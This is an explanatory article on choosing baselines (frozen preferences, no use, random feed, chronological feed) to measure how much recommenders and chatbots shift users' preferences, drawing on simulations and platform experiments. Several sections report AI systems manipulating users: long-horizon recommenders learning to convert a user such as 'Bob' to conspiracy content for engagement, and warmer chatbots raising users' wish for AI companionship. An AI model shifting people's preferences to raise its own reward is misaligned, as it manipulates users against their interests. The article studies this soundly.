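# Baselines for measuring how much an AI system changes a person's preferences

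## What it means for a system to change someone's preferences

Measuring how much an AI system changes a person's preferences means comparing how those preferences developed while the person used the system with how they would have developed in some other situation. Researchers call this hypothetical course the baseline. They need one because people's interests and opinions change anyway. Someone who reads more political news after a year on a video app may also have changed jobs and lived through an election, and the app may account for only part of the difference. The size of that part depends on which of several possible situations the researcher chooses for comparison.

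Most of the formal work is about recommender systems, the software that selects the videos, posts, songs or products a person sees on a platform such as YouTube. At each step, the recommender shows a *slate*, a list of items, and the person chooses one. The *policy* is the rule that determines the next slate based on past slates and choices. *Engagement* is the response that the platform counts, such as clicks or minutes watched, and platforms generally design their policies to maximize it. A *myopic* policy is designed to maximize engagement at the next step only, while a *long-horizon* policy is designed to maximize total engagement over many steps. Long-horizon policies usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. A chatbot fits this scheme loosely, with its replies in place of slates.

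### Preferences as a list of numbers

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, a list of numbers, and each item x as a list of the same length. The value the person gets from item x is uₜ · x, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose the list has two entries, one for political news and one for sport, and a reader's vector is (0.2, 0.8). A purely political article, (1, 0), is worth 0.2 to her. A match report, (0, 1), is worth 0.8, and an article about public money for a stadium, (0.5, 0.5), is worth 0.5. If her vector a year later is (0.6, 0.8), the same political article is worth 0.6 to her. This change in her vector is a preference shift, whatever caused it.

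Researchers can observe slates and choices, but not uₜ. To infer preferences from choices, they assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person is to pick each item given her preferences and the slate. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one, the conditional logit, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its value. They argue that the problem is too hard to solve without such an assumption, because many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing could produce the same clicks.

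The vector also captures only part of what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" stand for whatever drives behaviour at a given moment, which leaves out long-term preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A vector inferred from clicks probably picks up mostly short-term wants, so a large shift in uₜ could mean that a person has come to care about politics, or only that she has got into the habit of clicking on political content.

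### Why a system might shift preferences

Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons: the catalogue may hold more content for some tastes, and a strong liking for one kind of content brings more engagement than a lukewarm interest in everything. Preferences are also easier to satisfy when people choose more predictably. In the logit model, a number usually written β sets how closely choices follow preferences. When the reader above chooses between the political article and the match report with β at 1, she picks the match report about 65% of the time, and her average engagement is about 0.59. With the same tastes and slate but β at 4, she picks it about 92% of the time, and her average is 0.75. In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues let β vary with a user's preferences, so users in one region of preference space chose more predictably,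 and a recommender could gain by moving people there.

A policy that plans ahead may accept a loss now if changing a person's preferences brings it more reward later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy content. The first showing scores −100 but turns him into a believer, after which each further showing scores +100. Over three steps or more, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur does best by converting him. This can happen without any engineer intending it. Myopic policies also shift preferences, though without planning to. In the 2022 simulation, the myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less.

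Engagement scores do not measure preference change. They record how much a person responds to content given the preferences she has when she sees it, however she came to have them. A system could overwrite someone's tastes completely and still score well as long as she kept clicking. In a 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a long-horizon recommender collected more engagement than a myopic one, 7.49 against 5.71. When they scored the same items by the preferences users had started with, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. They had built the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, so these figures do not estimate what happens on real platforms. They do show that engagement can go up even when the content would have been worth nothing to users by their original preferences.

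Measuring diversity as well as engagement does not necessarily help an auditor identify a system that pushes people's preferences. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that only showed items in the direction the user's preferences had just moved. It kept users' tastes drifting, and it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the diversity of what users consumed. An auditor comparing the two systems on those scores would have preferred the one designed to keep shifting people's preferences.

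### The before-and-after problem

The difference between a person's preferences before they start using a system and their preferences later may not be the system's effect, because outside events and growing older can also change people between the two measurements. Other fields have long understood this problem. Campbell and Stanley (1966), in their handbook of research designs, class the one-group comparison of "before" and "after" as "pre-experimental". *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of depression. Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller found in a 2001 review that patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before they received any treatment. A therapist who compared only before and after would have attributed that improvement to the treatment.

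Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that preferences differ between generations, change with life stage, and vary with hunger, stress or money worries. Adolescents, for example, put more weight on novelty and their friends' approval, while older people put more on meaningful relationships. These influences continue while a person is using a recommender.

A small model makes the mixing visible. Curmei and colleagues turn findings from psychology into rules for how a preference vector changes from one step to the next. Under *mere exposure*, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the recommender has just shown. Under *hedonic adaptation*, they move a fixed fraction of the way back to a personal resting point, whatever the recommender shows. Put the two together and the update is

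uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + a(vₜ − uₜ) + b(m − uₜ),

where vₜ is the item shown, m is the resting point, and a and b are the two fractions. Only the first bracket involves the recommender. Curmei and colleagues did not test these rules on data from a live platform, so they are best read as plausible guesses.

As an example with invented numbers, a person's interest in cycling videos starts at 0.2 and has a resting point of 0.4. The recommender shows only cycling videos (items at 1), and a and b are both 0.1. The interest rises to 0.30 after one step and 0.38 after two, a before-and-after difference of 0.18. Without the recommender it would have risen to 0.22 and then 0.238, so the recommender's contribution is 0.38 − 0.238 = 0.142. Adding up the recommender's pulls along the path that occurred gives a different figure, 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15, because the drift at the second step depends on where the first step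 left the person. Even when the rules are known, finding the contribution requires running the whole path again without the recommender.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which sets out the statistician Donald Rubin's model of cause and effect, starts from the point that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause. "The feed raised her interest" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies what she would have had instead of the feed. In the model, each person has two potential outcomes, one under the treatment and one under the control, and the effect is the difference between them. A researcher can observe only one of these outcomes for the same person, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a pupil who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend it on the old one.

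Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume enough stability that a measurement at one time can stand in for a measurement at another. This works for a light switch, because we can assume that the dark room would have stayed dark if nobody had flipped the switch. A before-and-after comparison of preferences also assumes that the person would have stayed the same without the system, but the evidence on drift gives little reason to believe that. The second way is to expose one group to the system and another to the control, then compare the averages. A good experiment of this kind can estimate a feed's average effect on people, but not its effect on a particular user.

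Assuming that a person's preferences would have stayed the same without the system can also hide an effect completely. For example, someone's interest in politics might have faded from 20 to 10 points after an election if their feed hadn't kept it at 20. A before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though the feed made a difference of 10 points.

### One person, four answers

The useful quantity is the *induced shift*, a person's preferences under the system minus her preferences at the same moment under a chosen baseline. Carroll et al. (2024) say that anyone who claims a system influenced a person must answer "relative to what?"

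Maya is an invented user of a platform with a personalised feed. Her interest in political news, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 20 when she joins and 50 a year later. Because she is invented, we can also specify what her interest would have been after that year without the personalised feed. With no feed, it would have been 30. With a random feed, which ignores her history and shows a mix that mirrors the catalogue, it would have been 26. With a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts she follows, it would have been 42.

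| Baseline | Maya's interest under the baseline | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Her own starting point | 20 | 30 |
| No feed | 30 | 20 |
| Random feed | 26 | 24 |
| Chronological feed | 42 | 8 |

The largest answer is nearly four times the smallest, and none of the difference comes from measurement error. The figure of 30 rests on the assumption that Maya's interest would otherwise have stayed the same, so it includes 10 points she would have gained with no feed. Using the random feed as the baseline gives a larger shift than using no feed, because a random mix would have left her slightly less interested than staying off the platform. Using the chronological feed gives a small shift because the accounts she follows already post a lot about politics, and that feed alone would have taken her most of the way to 50.

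An auditor who allowed a shift of up to 10 points would pass the personalised feed against the chronological one and fail it against the other three. Which comparison makes sense depends partly on who is asking. A platform choosing between two feeds would look at the 8-point shift, while the 20-point shift is more useful to a parent deciding whether a teenager should have an account at all. With a real Maya, a researcher could estimate only the starting value of 20 and the final value of 50 from her clicks or survey answers, and would have to estimate every other number in the table from other people or from a model.

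### The choices behind any measure

Measuring an induced shift requires three choices, and Maya's table shows one of them, the choice of counterfactual. Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. Kanwal and Tran compare the system with a reference policy that they deliberately leave open. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that educational software might be better compared with a human tutor, who also tries to change what the pupil wants.

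The comparison also depends on when the two paths separate. Suppose an auditor arrives six months into Maya's year and asks what would happen if she left the feed that day. The comparison would miss any effect the feed had in the first six months, because that effect is already part of her starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish between predicting a user's future preferences and the harder task of estimating how those preferences would have developed if another policy had been in place since the first interaction.

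The last choice is how to measure the distance between actual and baseline preferences. For Maya it is a subtraction, because she has one interest on one scale. With a longer vector there are many options. If political interest ends up 20 points above the baseline and interest in sport 10 points below it, adding the absolute gaps gives 30, while the ordinary straight-line distance is about 22. Carroll and colleagues instead take the items the person chose under the system and measure how much more she values them with her actual preferences than she would have with the baseline ones. A lost interest in gardening doesn't affect this measure if the items she chose have nothing to do with gardening.

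Kanwal and Tran compare the expected preferences under the two policies, which can hide a system's influence. If a system were equally likely to move a person to 0 or to 100, and the baseline would have left her at 50 for certain, the expected values would be equal and the distance would be zero. The 2024 definition from Carroll and colleagues compares all possible paths and their probabilities, so it would count that system as influencing her, but it doesn't measure how much. Kanwal and Tran also add up the gap at every step and limit how large it can be at any single step, so their measure still detects influence when a feed moves a person far from her baseline in spring and returns her to it by December.

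## Comparing with the person's earlier preferences or with no use at all

The easiest baseline to use is the person's own starting point, which is the 20 in the first row of Maya's table. An auditor measures her preferences when she joins, uses that value as the baseline for the whole period, and attributes every later difference to the system. The auditor needs no control group and no theory of how people's preferences drift.

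### Freezing the person at the start

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues offered this as the simplest example of *safe shifts*, a list of preference changes that a designer is willing to trust. Here the list has one entry, which is no change at all. They set the baseline at u₀, the preference vector at time 0, for every later step, and add up

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u₀],

where xₜ is the item the person chose at step t under the system and E is the average over the choices she might have made. This is the distance measure already described, with u₀ as the baseline.

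In the previous section, the reader's vector went from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8). Every time she chooses the purely political article, the sum grows by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Choosing the match report adds nothing, because her liking for sport has not changed. Fifty political articles after the change add 20 to the sum, and a hundred add 40. Her preferences changed only once, but the sum keeps growing for as long as she acts on that change.

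The terms can also be negative. Suppose her liking for sport falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but she keeps clicking on match reports out of habit. Each of those clicks now contributes −0.4, which cancels the contribution of one political article. Carroll and colleagues describe this baseline as flagging any deviation from the initial preferences, but their formula adds to the score only for new interests and subtracts for faded ones. An auditor who wants to detect both kinds of change would need absolute values or some other distance, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that other distances could easily replace theirs.

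They call the proposal "very crude" and object that not every change is unwanted. A boy who joins a video platform at twelve for the cartoons and is watching chemistry lectures at fifteen has moved a long way from u₀. So has a woman who has learned enough Spanish to enjoy Spanish films. The frozen baseline doesn't distinguish either of them from a user whom the feed has drawn into conspiracy theories. The total also grows with time and with learning, so scores are worst for young users and for software meant to teach, including a language app that works perfectly.

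The problem shows up even in Carroll and colleagues' own simulation. Users who saw random slates did not stay where they started. Their preferences drifted, and in the opposite direction from the one in which the engagement-maximising recommenders pushed them. An auditor using u₀ would record that drift as an effect of a recommender that ignored everything about the user. (A system trained only to keep people close to u₀ would have a reason to hold them still, which is a problem for training objectives.)

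The frozen baseline is reasonable over short periods. Over a single evening, growing up and changing jobs barely affect a person's preferences, so Holland's light-switch assumption, that things would otherwise have stayed as they were, is close to true. The frozen baseline is also the only one an auditor can apply to each person separately, using a choice model to infer preferences from clicks. Carroll and colleagues meant a flag only to prompt a closer look, so a false alarm does little harm. Over months and years, the period people mostly worry about, Holland's assumption fails.

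### Taking the system away

The alternative is to compare the person's current preferences with those they would have on the same date without the system. The effects of elections, birthdays and new jobs are then present in both cases and cancel out. Researchers estimate the difference by comparing groups, as Holland describes. Most of the people they want to study already have accounts, so they usually take the platform away from a random group instead of giving it to one. The effect of withdrawal is the induced shift with its sign reversed. If leaving Facebook makes people less polarised, then by this baseline using Facebook had made them more polarised.

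In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly chose some of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. *Issue polarisation*, the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy questions, fell by 0.10 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores between people). *Affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than the other, fell by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

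These outcomes are opinions and feelings, not preferences over items in a feed. The same experiment did find a shift in one ordinary preference. Compared with a month without it, using Facebook made people want it more. After the four weeks, people who had deactivated put a lower value on Facebook than the control group did, and they continued to use it less.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The control group's short break made the two experiences more alike, so that people in one group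 would be less likely to drop out or to guess what answers the researchers hoped for. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five further weeks away, from 30 September to 3 November, rather than six weeks away compared with ordinary use.

On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the deactivation group still used the platform, compared with close to 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues therefore scaled up the estimates to reflect the effect of stopping completely. The scaled estimates apply to people whom $150 would persuade to quit.

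| Outcome (standard deviations) | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 (not significant) | −0.030 (not significant) |
| Issue polarisation | not significant, within ±0.04 | not significant, within ±0.04 |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Participation fell mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, which are harder to do without an account. Turnout did not change detectably. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news (−0.098) and trusted political information from Facebook slightly less.

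The 2020 result rules out an effect on issue polarisation as large as the one from 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggest two untested explanations. One is that the questions covered different issues. The other is that people heard about politics from so many sources in a presidential election year that removing one may have made little difference. If the second explanation is right, the no-use baseline depends on when it is measured. Someone without Facebook still heard a lot about the election in October 2020, but might hear very little about politics in a quieter month.

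The estimated effect of Facebook on affective polarisation, 0.031 standard deviations, is close to zero compared with the differences between individuals, but less negligible compared with the national trend. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The Facebook estimate equals about a year and a half of that growth, though its margin of error runs from practically zero to twice the estimate.

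### What stays in place when one person leaves

People who give up Facebook do something else with the time. The 2018 participants watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. In 2020, some participants let the researchers track their phones, and those in the control group used the Facebook app for about 43 minutes a day. Those who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 more on news apps. This accounts for about a quarter of the 43 minutes, and the tracking did not show where the rest went. People who left Instagram spent 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, which replaced more than half of the 16 minutes a day that Instagram had taken.

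A withdrawal experiment estimates the effect of one platform relative to whatever replaces it, as Allcott and colleagues say. Maya's baseline of 30 without the feed is right only if she replaces it with something that has little effect on her interest in politics. If she moved to another app with its own personalised feed, her interest might reach 44, and leaving the first feed would appear to lower it by only 6 points. That figure is useful for deciding whether to delete one app, but it doesn't show that personalised feeds barely matter, since both apps could be raising her interest in the same way. Researchers can avoid much of this substitution by keeping people on the platform and changing only how it ranks posts, but then their baseline is another feed.

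Maya's friends are still on the platform and repeat at dinner what they read there, and news outlets still choose stories with Facebook's audience in mind. Participants in the 2020 experiment could also still use WhatsApp and Messenger. All of this probably keeps a person who leaves closer to where she would have been had she stayed, so the experiment would understate what the platform does to a society that uses it. The experiment could also overstate the effect, because someone who leaves alone may miss invitations and lose touch with people, which would not happen if nobody had the platform and her friends made their plans elsewhere. "Maya without Facebook" and "a world without Facebook" are therefore different baselines. Maya's parents care about the first, but a legislator considering a ban needs the second, which Allcott and colleagues warn their experiment cannot estimate.

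The participants had also been using these platforms before the study, many of them presumably for years, and five weeks off does not undo that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's interest in politics would settle at 0.4 without the feed, and that years of use have raised it to 0.9 and hold it there. Suppose also that after she leaves, it moves a tenth of the remaining way back each week, as in the hedonic-adaptation rule of Curmei and colleagues. After five weeks her interest is about 0.70, so the measured effect is 0.20, when the feed's whole effect is 0.5. If her interest did not drift back at all, the measured effect would be zero, however much the feed had changed her. A null result from a short withdrawal is therefore compatible both with no influence and with lasting influence. It does count against the possibility that the platform keeps people polarised only through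 a daily influence that wears off within weeks.

Some effects of the withdrawal lasted. In the weeks after payments stopped, the former deactivation group spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control group, so at least one preference did not go back to what it was when the old conditions returned.

Experiments that ask people to stop using a system are also limited by who agrees to take part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment. About 673,000 clicked on the invitation, 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate, and 19,857 of those met the remaining conditions. The researchers weighted the sample to match Facebook's US users on race, party, education and activity, but they could not weight for how attached people were to the platform. The most attached users would have refused the offer, and they may be the ones Facebook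 has changed most.

### Chatbot trials

For chatbots, researchers have run month-long randomised trials, but the two largest discussed here have no group that went without AI.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined a type of topic (personal, non-personal or whatever they liked) with text or one of two voices. Before and after the experiment, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or several of these, so a person could add the chatbot and still choose people.

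| Assigned topics | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change (points) | Change in choosing a human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

All nine groups used ChatGPT, so +11.6 is a before-and-after change, with the participants' own starting preferences as the baseline. It may include change that would have happened anyway. If people who spent the same month without a daily chat would have become 3 points more willing to confide in a chatbot, perhaps because friends were trying it, the personal conversations added 8.6 points and the non-personal ones took away 4.2. If such people would have become 3 points less willing, the personal conversations added 14.6 points and the non-personal ones added 1.8. The trial's data can't show which of these is right.

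The study by Shi and colleagues does support a comparison between topics. The personal group moved 12.8 points further towards AI than the non-personal group, and that gap stays the same whatever people without AI would have done. After adjusting for starting preferences, the study found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones, and a little over twice as high with open-ended ones. The open-ended result is more relevant to everyday use, because only about 10% of those conversations were about emotional support, against 43% in the personal group, yet the shift was nearly as large.

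The large gap between the groups at the start, 31.6% against 20.2%, weakens even this comparison. With around 330 people per topic, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap. One possible cause is uneven losses between the groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis after the researchers removed those who withdrew, missed surveys or skipped too many sessions. Those who remained had talked to a chatbot daily for a month, so they were probably more open to AI than most people. The outcome also relies on what people said they would do, since nobody tracked whom they turned to.

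Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that did have a comparison without AI. Participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and then had a five-minute text chat with whichever one the researchers randomly assigned. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Based on the study's head-counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI before the chat. Most of the 25-point gap therefore came from the human group, which moved about 17 points away from AI, while the AI group barely moved.

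Five minutes with an AI shifted people's preferences by about 2 points compared with their starting preferences, and by 25 points compared with five minutes with a human stranger. The 2 points are approximate because the question changed slightly, from the experience people had just recalled to their next one. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI increased people's willingness to choose it again, but on these numbers it would be at least as fair to say that talking to a person increased people's willingness to choose a person. The researchers acknowledge that outside the laboratory people would often turn to a friend, a partner or a therapist rather than a stranger.

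The other month-long trial varied the chatbot's manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning inclined to joke, claim feelings and show personal interest in the user. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model unchanged) to +1. At the end, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After adjusting for earlier answers, those who had the warmer versions scored 5.83 points higher than those who had the colder ones.

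Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot's manner changes what people want from chatbots. But the comparison is between warm and cold AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from warm versions attracting people and how much from cold ones putting them off. The cold versions are also an odd reference point for real products, since Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 scores about +0.28 on their scale, already on the warm side.

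The closest group to one with no use was 1,506 people in a separate study, recruited from the same pool, who had one session with the chatbot and then no further contact with it for a month. After that month, there was no detectable difference in interest in companionship between those who had talked to a warm version and those who had talked to a cold one. People who had talked to the AI all month reported more interest than this group. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and they say the comparison between them is not causal. People who sign up for twenty-one sessions may differ from people who sign up for one.

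This comparison matters most for the trial's well-being results, where changing the baseline changes how an apparent harm is interpreted. Participants who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics. However, they were no different from the single-session group, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though this interpretation depends on the comparison with the single-session group, which they did not randomise.

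Some changes can't be measured against a no-use baseline. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they were that their conversations with the AI had finished, and the answers rose over the month in every condition. Somebody who never had the conversations can't answer the question, or answers zero by default, and then any sadness counts as an induced shift. For preferences about the system itself, a difference from no use often shows little more than that the person has used it. The question about seeking companionship in future works better with this baseline, because a person who has never tried it can still have a view.

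### Finding people who do not use AI

It is still possible to run a chatbot trial with a proper no-AI group, but such a group is getting harder to form. Of the 981 people in the 28-day trial, 47% were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and 35% were using other assistants more often than that. In the UK trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. If researchers had told a random third of either sample to carry on as normal, many would have kept talking to chatbots. The trial would then estimate the effect of adding the assigned conversations to ordinary use, which is useful to know but smaller than the effect of AI.

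Researchers could recruit only people who have never used a chatbot. As use spreads, though, those people become a smaller and less typical group, and results from them may not hold for anyone else. Alternatively, researchers could pay regular users to stop, as the Facebook experiments did. This would have the same problems as those experiments, and substitution might well be worse. A person paid to give up ChatGPT can open Gemini or Claude in a minute and have much the same conversation, so researchers would have to block every assistant, including the ones built into search engines and phones. Even then, the person's friends would still pass on advice they got from chatbots.

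## Comparing with a neutral feed

When researchers keep people on a platform and change only what it shows them, the baseline is another feed. It is hard to find one that doesn't steer people itself.

### The random recommender

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean for preferences to change "naturally". Their ideal is an omniscient user with full control over how her own preferences develop. She can see all the content on the platform and take it in, so she doesn't depend on a small and possibly biased slate. No real person can do this, so researchers will never have data on such a user. (Whether her choices would carry any moral authority is a separate question.)

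As a substitute they use a *random recommender*, a policy whose slates mirror the catalogue and ignore the person's history. They call the changes a person would undergo with it *natural preference shifts*, and they predict those changes with a model trained on people's past choices. They acknowledge that random slates don't let anyone see everything, but argue that the slates at least remove the policy's agency. A random recommender may still change a person, but it doesn't respond to her. A policy that responds to a user's history can move her step by step towards tastes that bring more engagement, and it can give her a false idea of what the platform offers. If a feed shows a new user almost nothing but wellness videos, she may conclude that there is little else and settle for wellness.

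Carroll and colleagues also describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, which is a different ideal. People on a platform without a recommender could still search, subscribe to accounts or close the app, but users in the simulation had to pick one item from every slate. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing. With that option, many people would probably ignore most of a random feed, which would move this baseline closer to the no-use baseline.

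In the simulation, the long-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences by 8.58 measured against the random baseline and 7.57 against the frozen one, which uses their initial preferences. The first figure is the difference between the 7.49 in engagement it collected and the −1.09 the same items would have been worth to users with the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. It is probably larger because users drifted one way under random slates while the long-horizon recommender pushed them the other way. For the myopic recommender, the two distances are almost the same, 3.70 and 3.72. Under both baselines, the long-horizon recommender shifted preferences more than the myopic one.

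### What a random feed still pushes

A random feed has content, and the content comes from the catalogue. In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues treat a slate as a set of proportions, such as 50% politics and 50% sport. The probability that a person picks an item x is then

P(x) ∝ s(x) · exp(β x · u),

where s(x) is the item's share of the slate, u is her preference vector, and β sets how closely her choices follow her preferences. Her taste and the item's share both count.

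Suppose a person values politics at 1 and sport at 0, with β at 1. Her taste multiplies the odds of her picking politics by e, about 2.7. If a random feed draws from a catalogue that is half politics and half sport, she picks politics about 73% of the time. If the same feed draws from a catalogue that is 80% sport, the odds of her picking politics start at one to four, and she picks it only about 40% of the time, even though her preferences are the same.

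| Catalogue | Picks politics, β = 1 | Picks politics, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% politics, 50% sport | 73% | 98% |
| 20% politics, 80% sport | 40% | 93% |
| 1% politics, 99% sport | 3% | 36% |

A person whose choices follow her tastes closely (β at 4) can mostly ignore an uneven catalogue until the content she likes becomes very scarce. Someone with weaker or vaguer tastes mostly picks whatever is most common in the catalogue.

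The omniscient user would not have this problem, because she could find the politics she wanted however much sport surrounded it. Real slates are short, which would widen the gap. If the random recommender draws five items from the 80%-sport catalogue, about a third of the slates (0.8⁵) contain no politics, and the person's share of political choices falls from 40% to about 35%.

The catalogue can also change what she prefers. Under the mere-exposure rule from Curmei and colleagues, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown. If that fraction is 0.1 and her interest in politics starts at 1, ten random items from the even catalogue leave her interest at 0.67 on average, and ten from the sport-heavy catalogue leave it at 0.48. A personalised feed that leaves her at 0.60 has therefore lowered her interest by 0.07 relative to the first baseline and raised it by 0.12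 relative to the second. An auditor could reverse the sign of the result by changing only the catalogue used for the baseline.

So it matters where the catalogue comes from. Its contents depend on who uploads, what the platform removes, and whether the auditor counts a thousand near-identical clips as a thousand items or one. Platforms that pay creators by audience size also give them a reason to make what the recommender already promotes. A random sample from the catalogue would then carry some of the recommender's influence, which the auditor wants to remove.

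Random slates were supposed to stop the policy from distorting people's beliefs about what is available, but in Carroll and colleagues' model of users they do so only when the catalogue has equal amounts of each kind of content. The simulated users expect future feeds to contain even more of whatever is most common in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that will suit the feeds they expect. The share they expect of each kind of content is proportional to the cube of its share in the current slate, so after a random slate with 80% sport and 20% politics, a user would expect about 98% sport in future (0.512 against 0.008). The simulation avoided the problem because its random recommender showed the same uniform slate at every step. On a real platform, showing every kind of content equally would be a different policy from mirroring the catalogue.

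It's not clear what the equivalent of a neutral feed would be for a chatbot. A chatbot has no catalogue to sample from, and one that gave random replies would be a very strange baseline.

### The chronological feed

The usual alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It has some advantages as a baseline. People have used it, since it was the ordinary feed before platforms introduced ranking algorithms, and its rule is simple enough for anyone to check.

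A chronological feed is also far from neutral, because it gives the most space to the accounts that post most. Suppose Maya follows 95 friends who each post once a day and five political accounts that each post ten times a day. The political accounts are 5% of the accounts she follows, but they write 50 of the 145 posts in her feed, or 34%. The feed also places an account that posts just before she opens the app above one that posted overnight. This is why her chronological feed left her interest in politics at 42 and a random one left it at 26.

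On X, formerly Twitter, posts from news organisations appeared significantly less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). The algorithm may demote news, but part of the gap could arise because news organisations tend to post all day and so take up more of a chronological feed. The comparison measures only the difference between the two feeds, so deciding which one is distorted requires a further standard.

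In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and co-authors worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Other researchers later disputed what the result meant, because Meta had changed its normal ranking during the study. If the changed ranking showed people less unreliable or inflammatory content than usual, the ranked and chronological feeds would have been more alike than in ordinary months, and the experiment would understate the effect of the ordinary algorithm. The objection has limits, since the feeds still differed substantially in political content. But it shows that a baseline experiment needs a stable description of both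 feeds, because the platform can change the ranked feed during the study even though the chronological feed follows a fixed rule.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiment tested only the effect of taking the algorithm away from people who had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one that reordered posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Working without the company, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to a feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

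Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. This let the researchers measure the effects of switching in both directions. Among chronological users, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among algorithmic users, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effects of switching it on, the two columns below would show similar numbers with opposite signs.

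| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Saw the criminal investigations into Trump as unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Negative sentiment towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
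| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people a modest 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining the questions about policy and current events. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. These figures compare people by the feed the researchers assigned to them, whether or not they kept to it. About 85% said they kept to it most of the time, so the effect on those who complied was probably a little larger.

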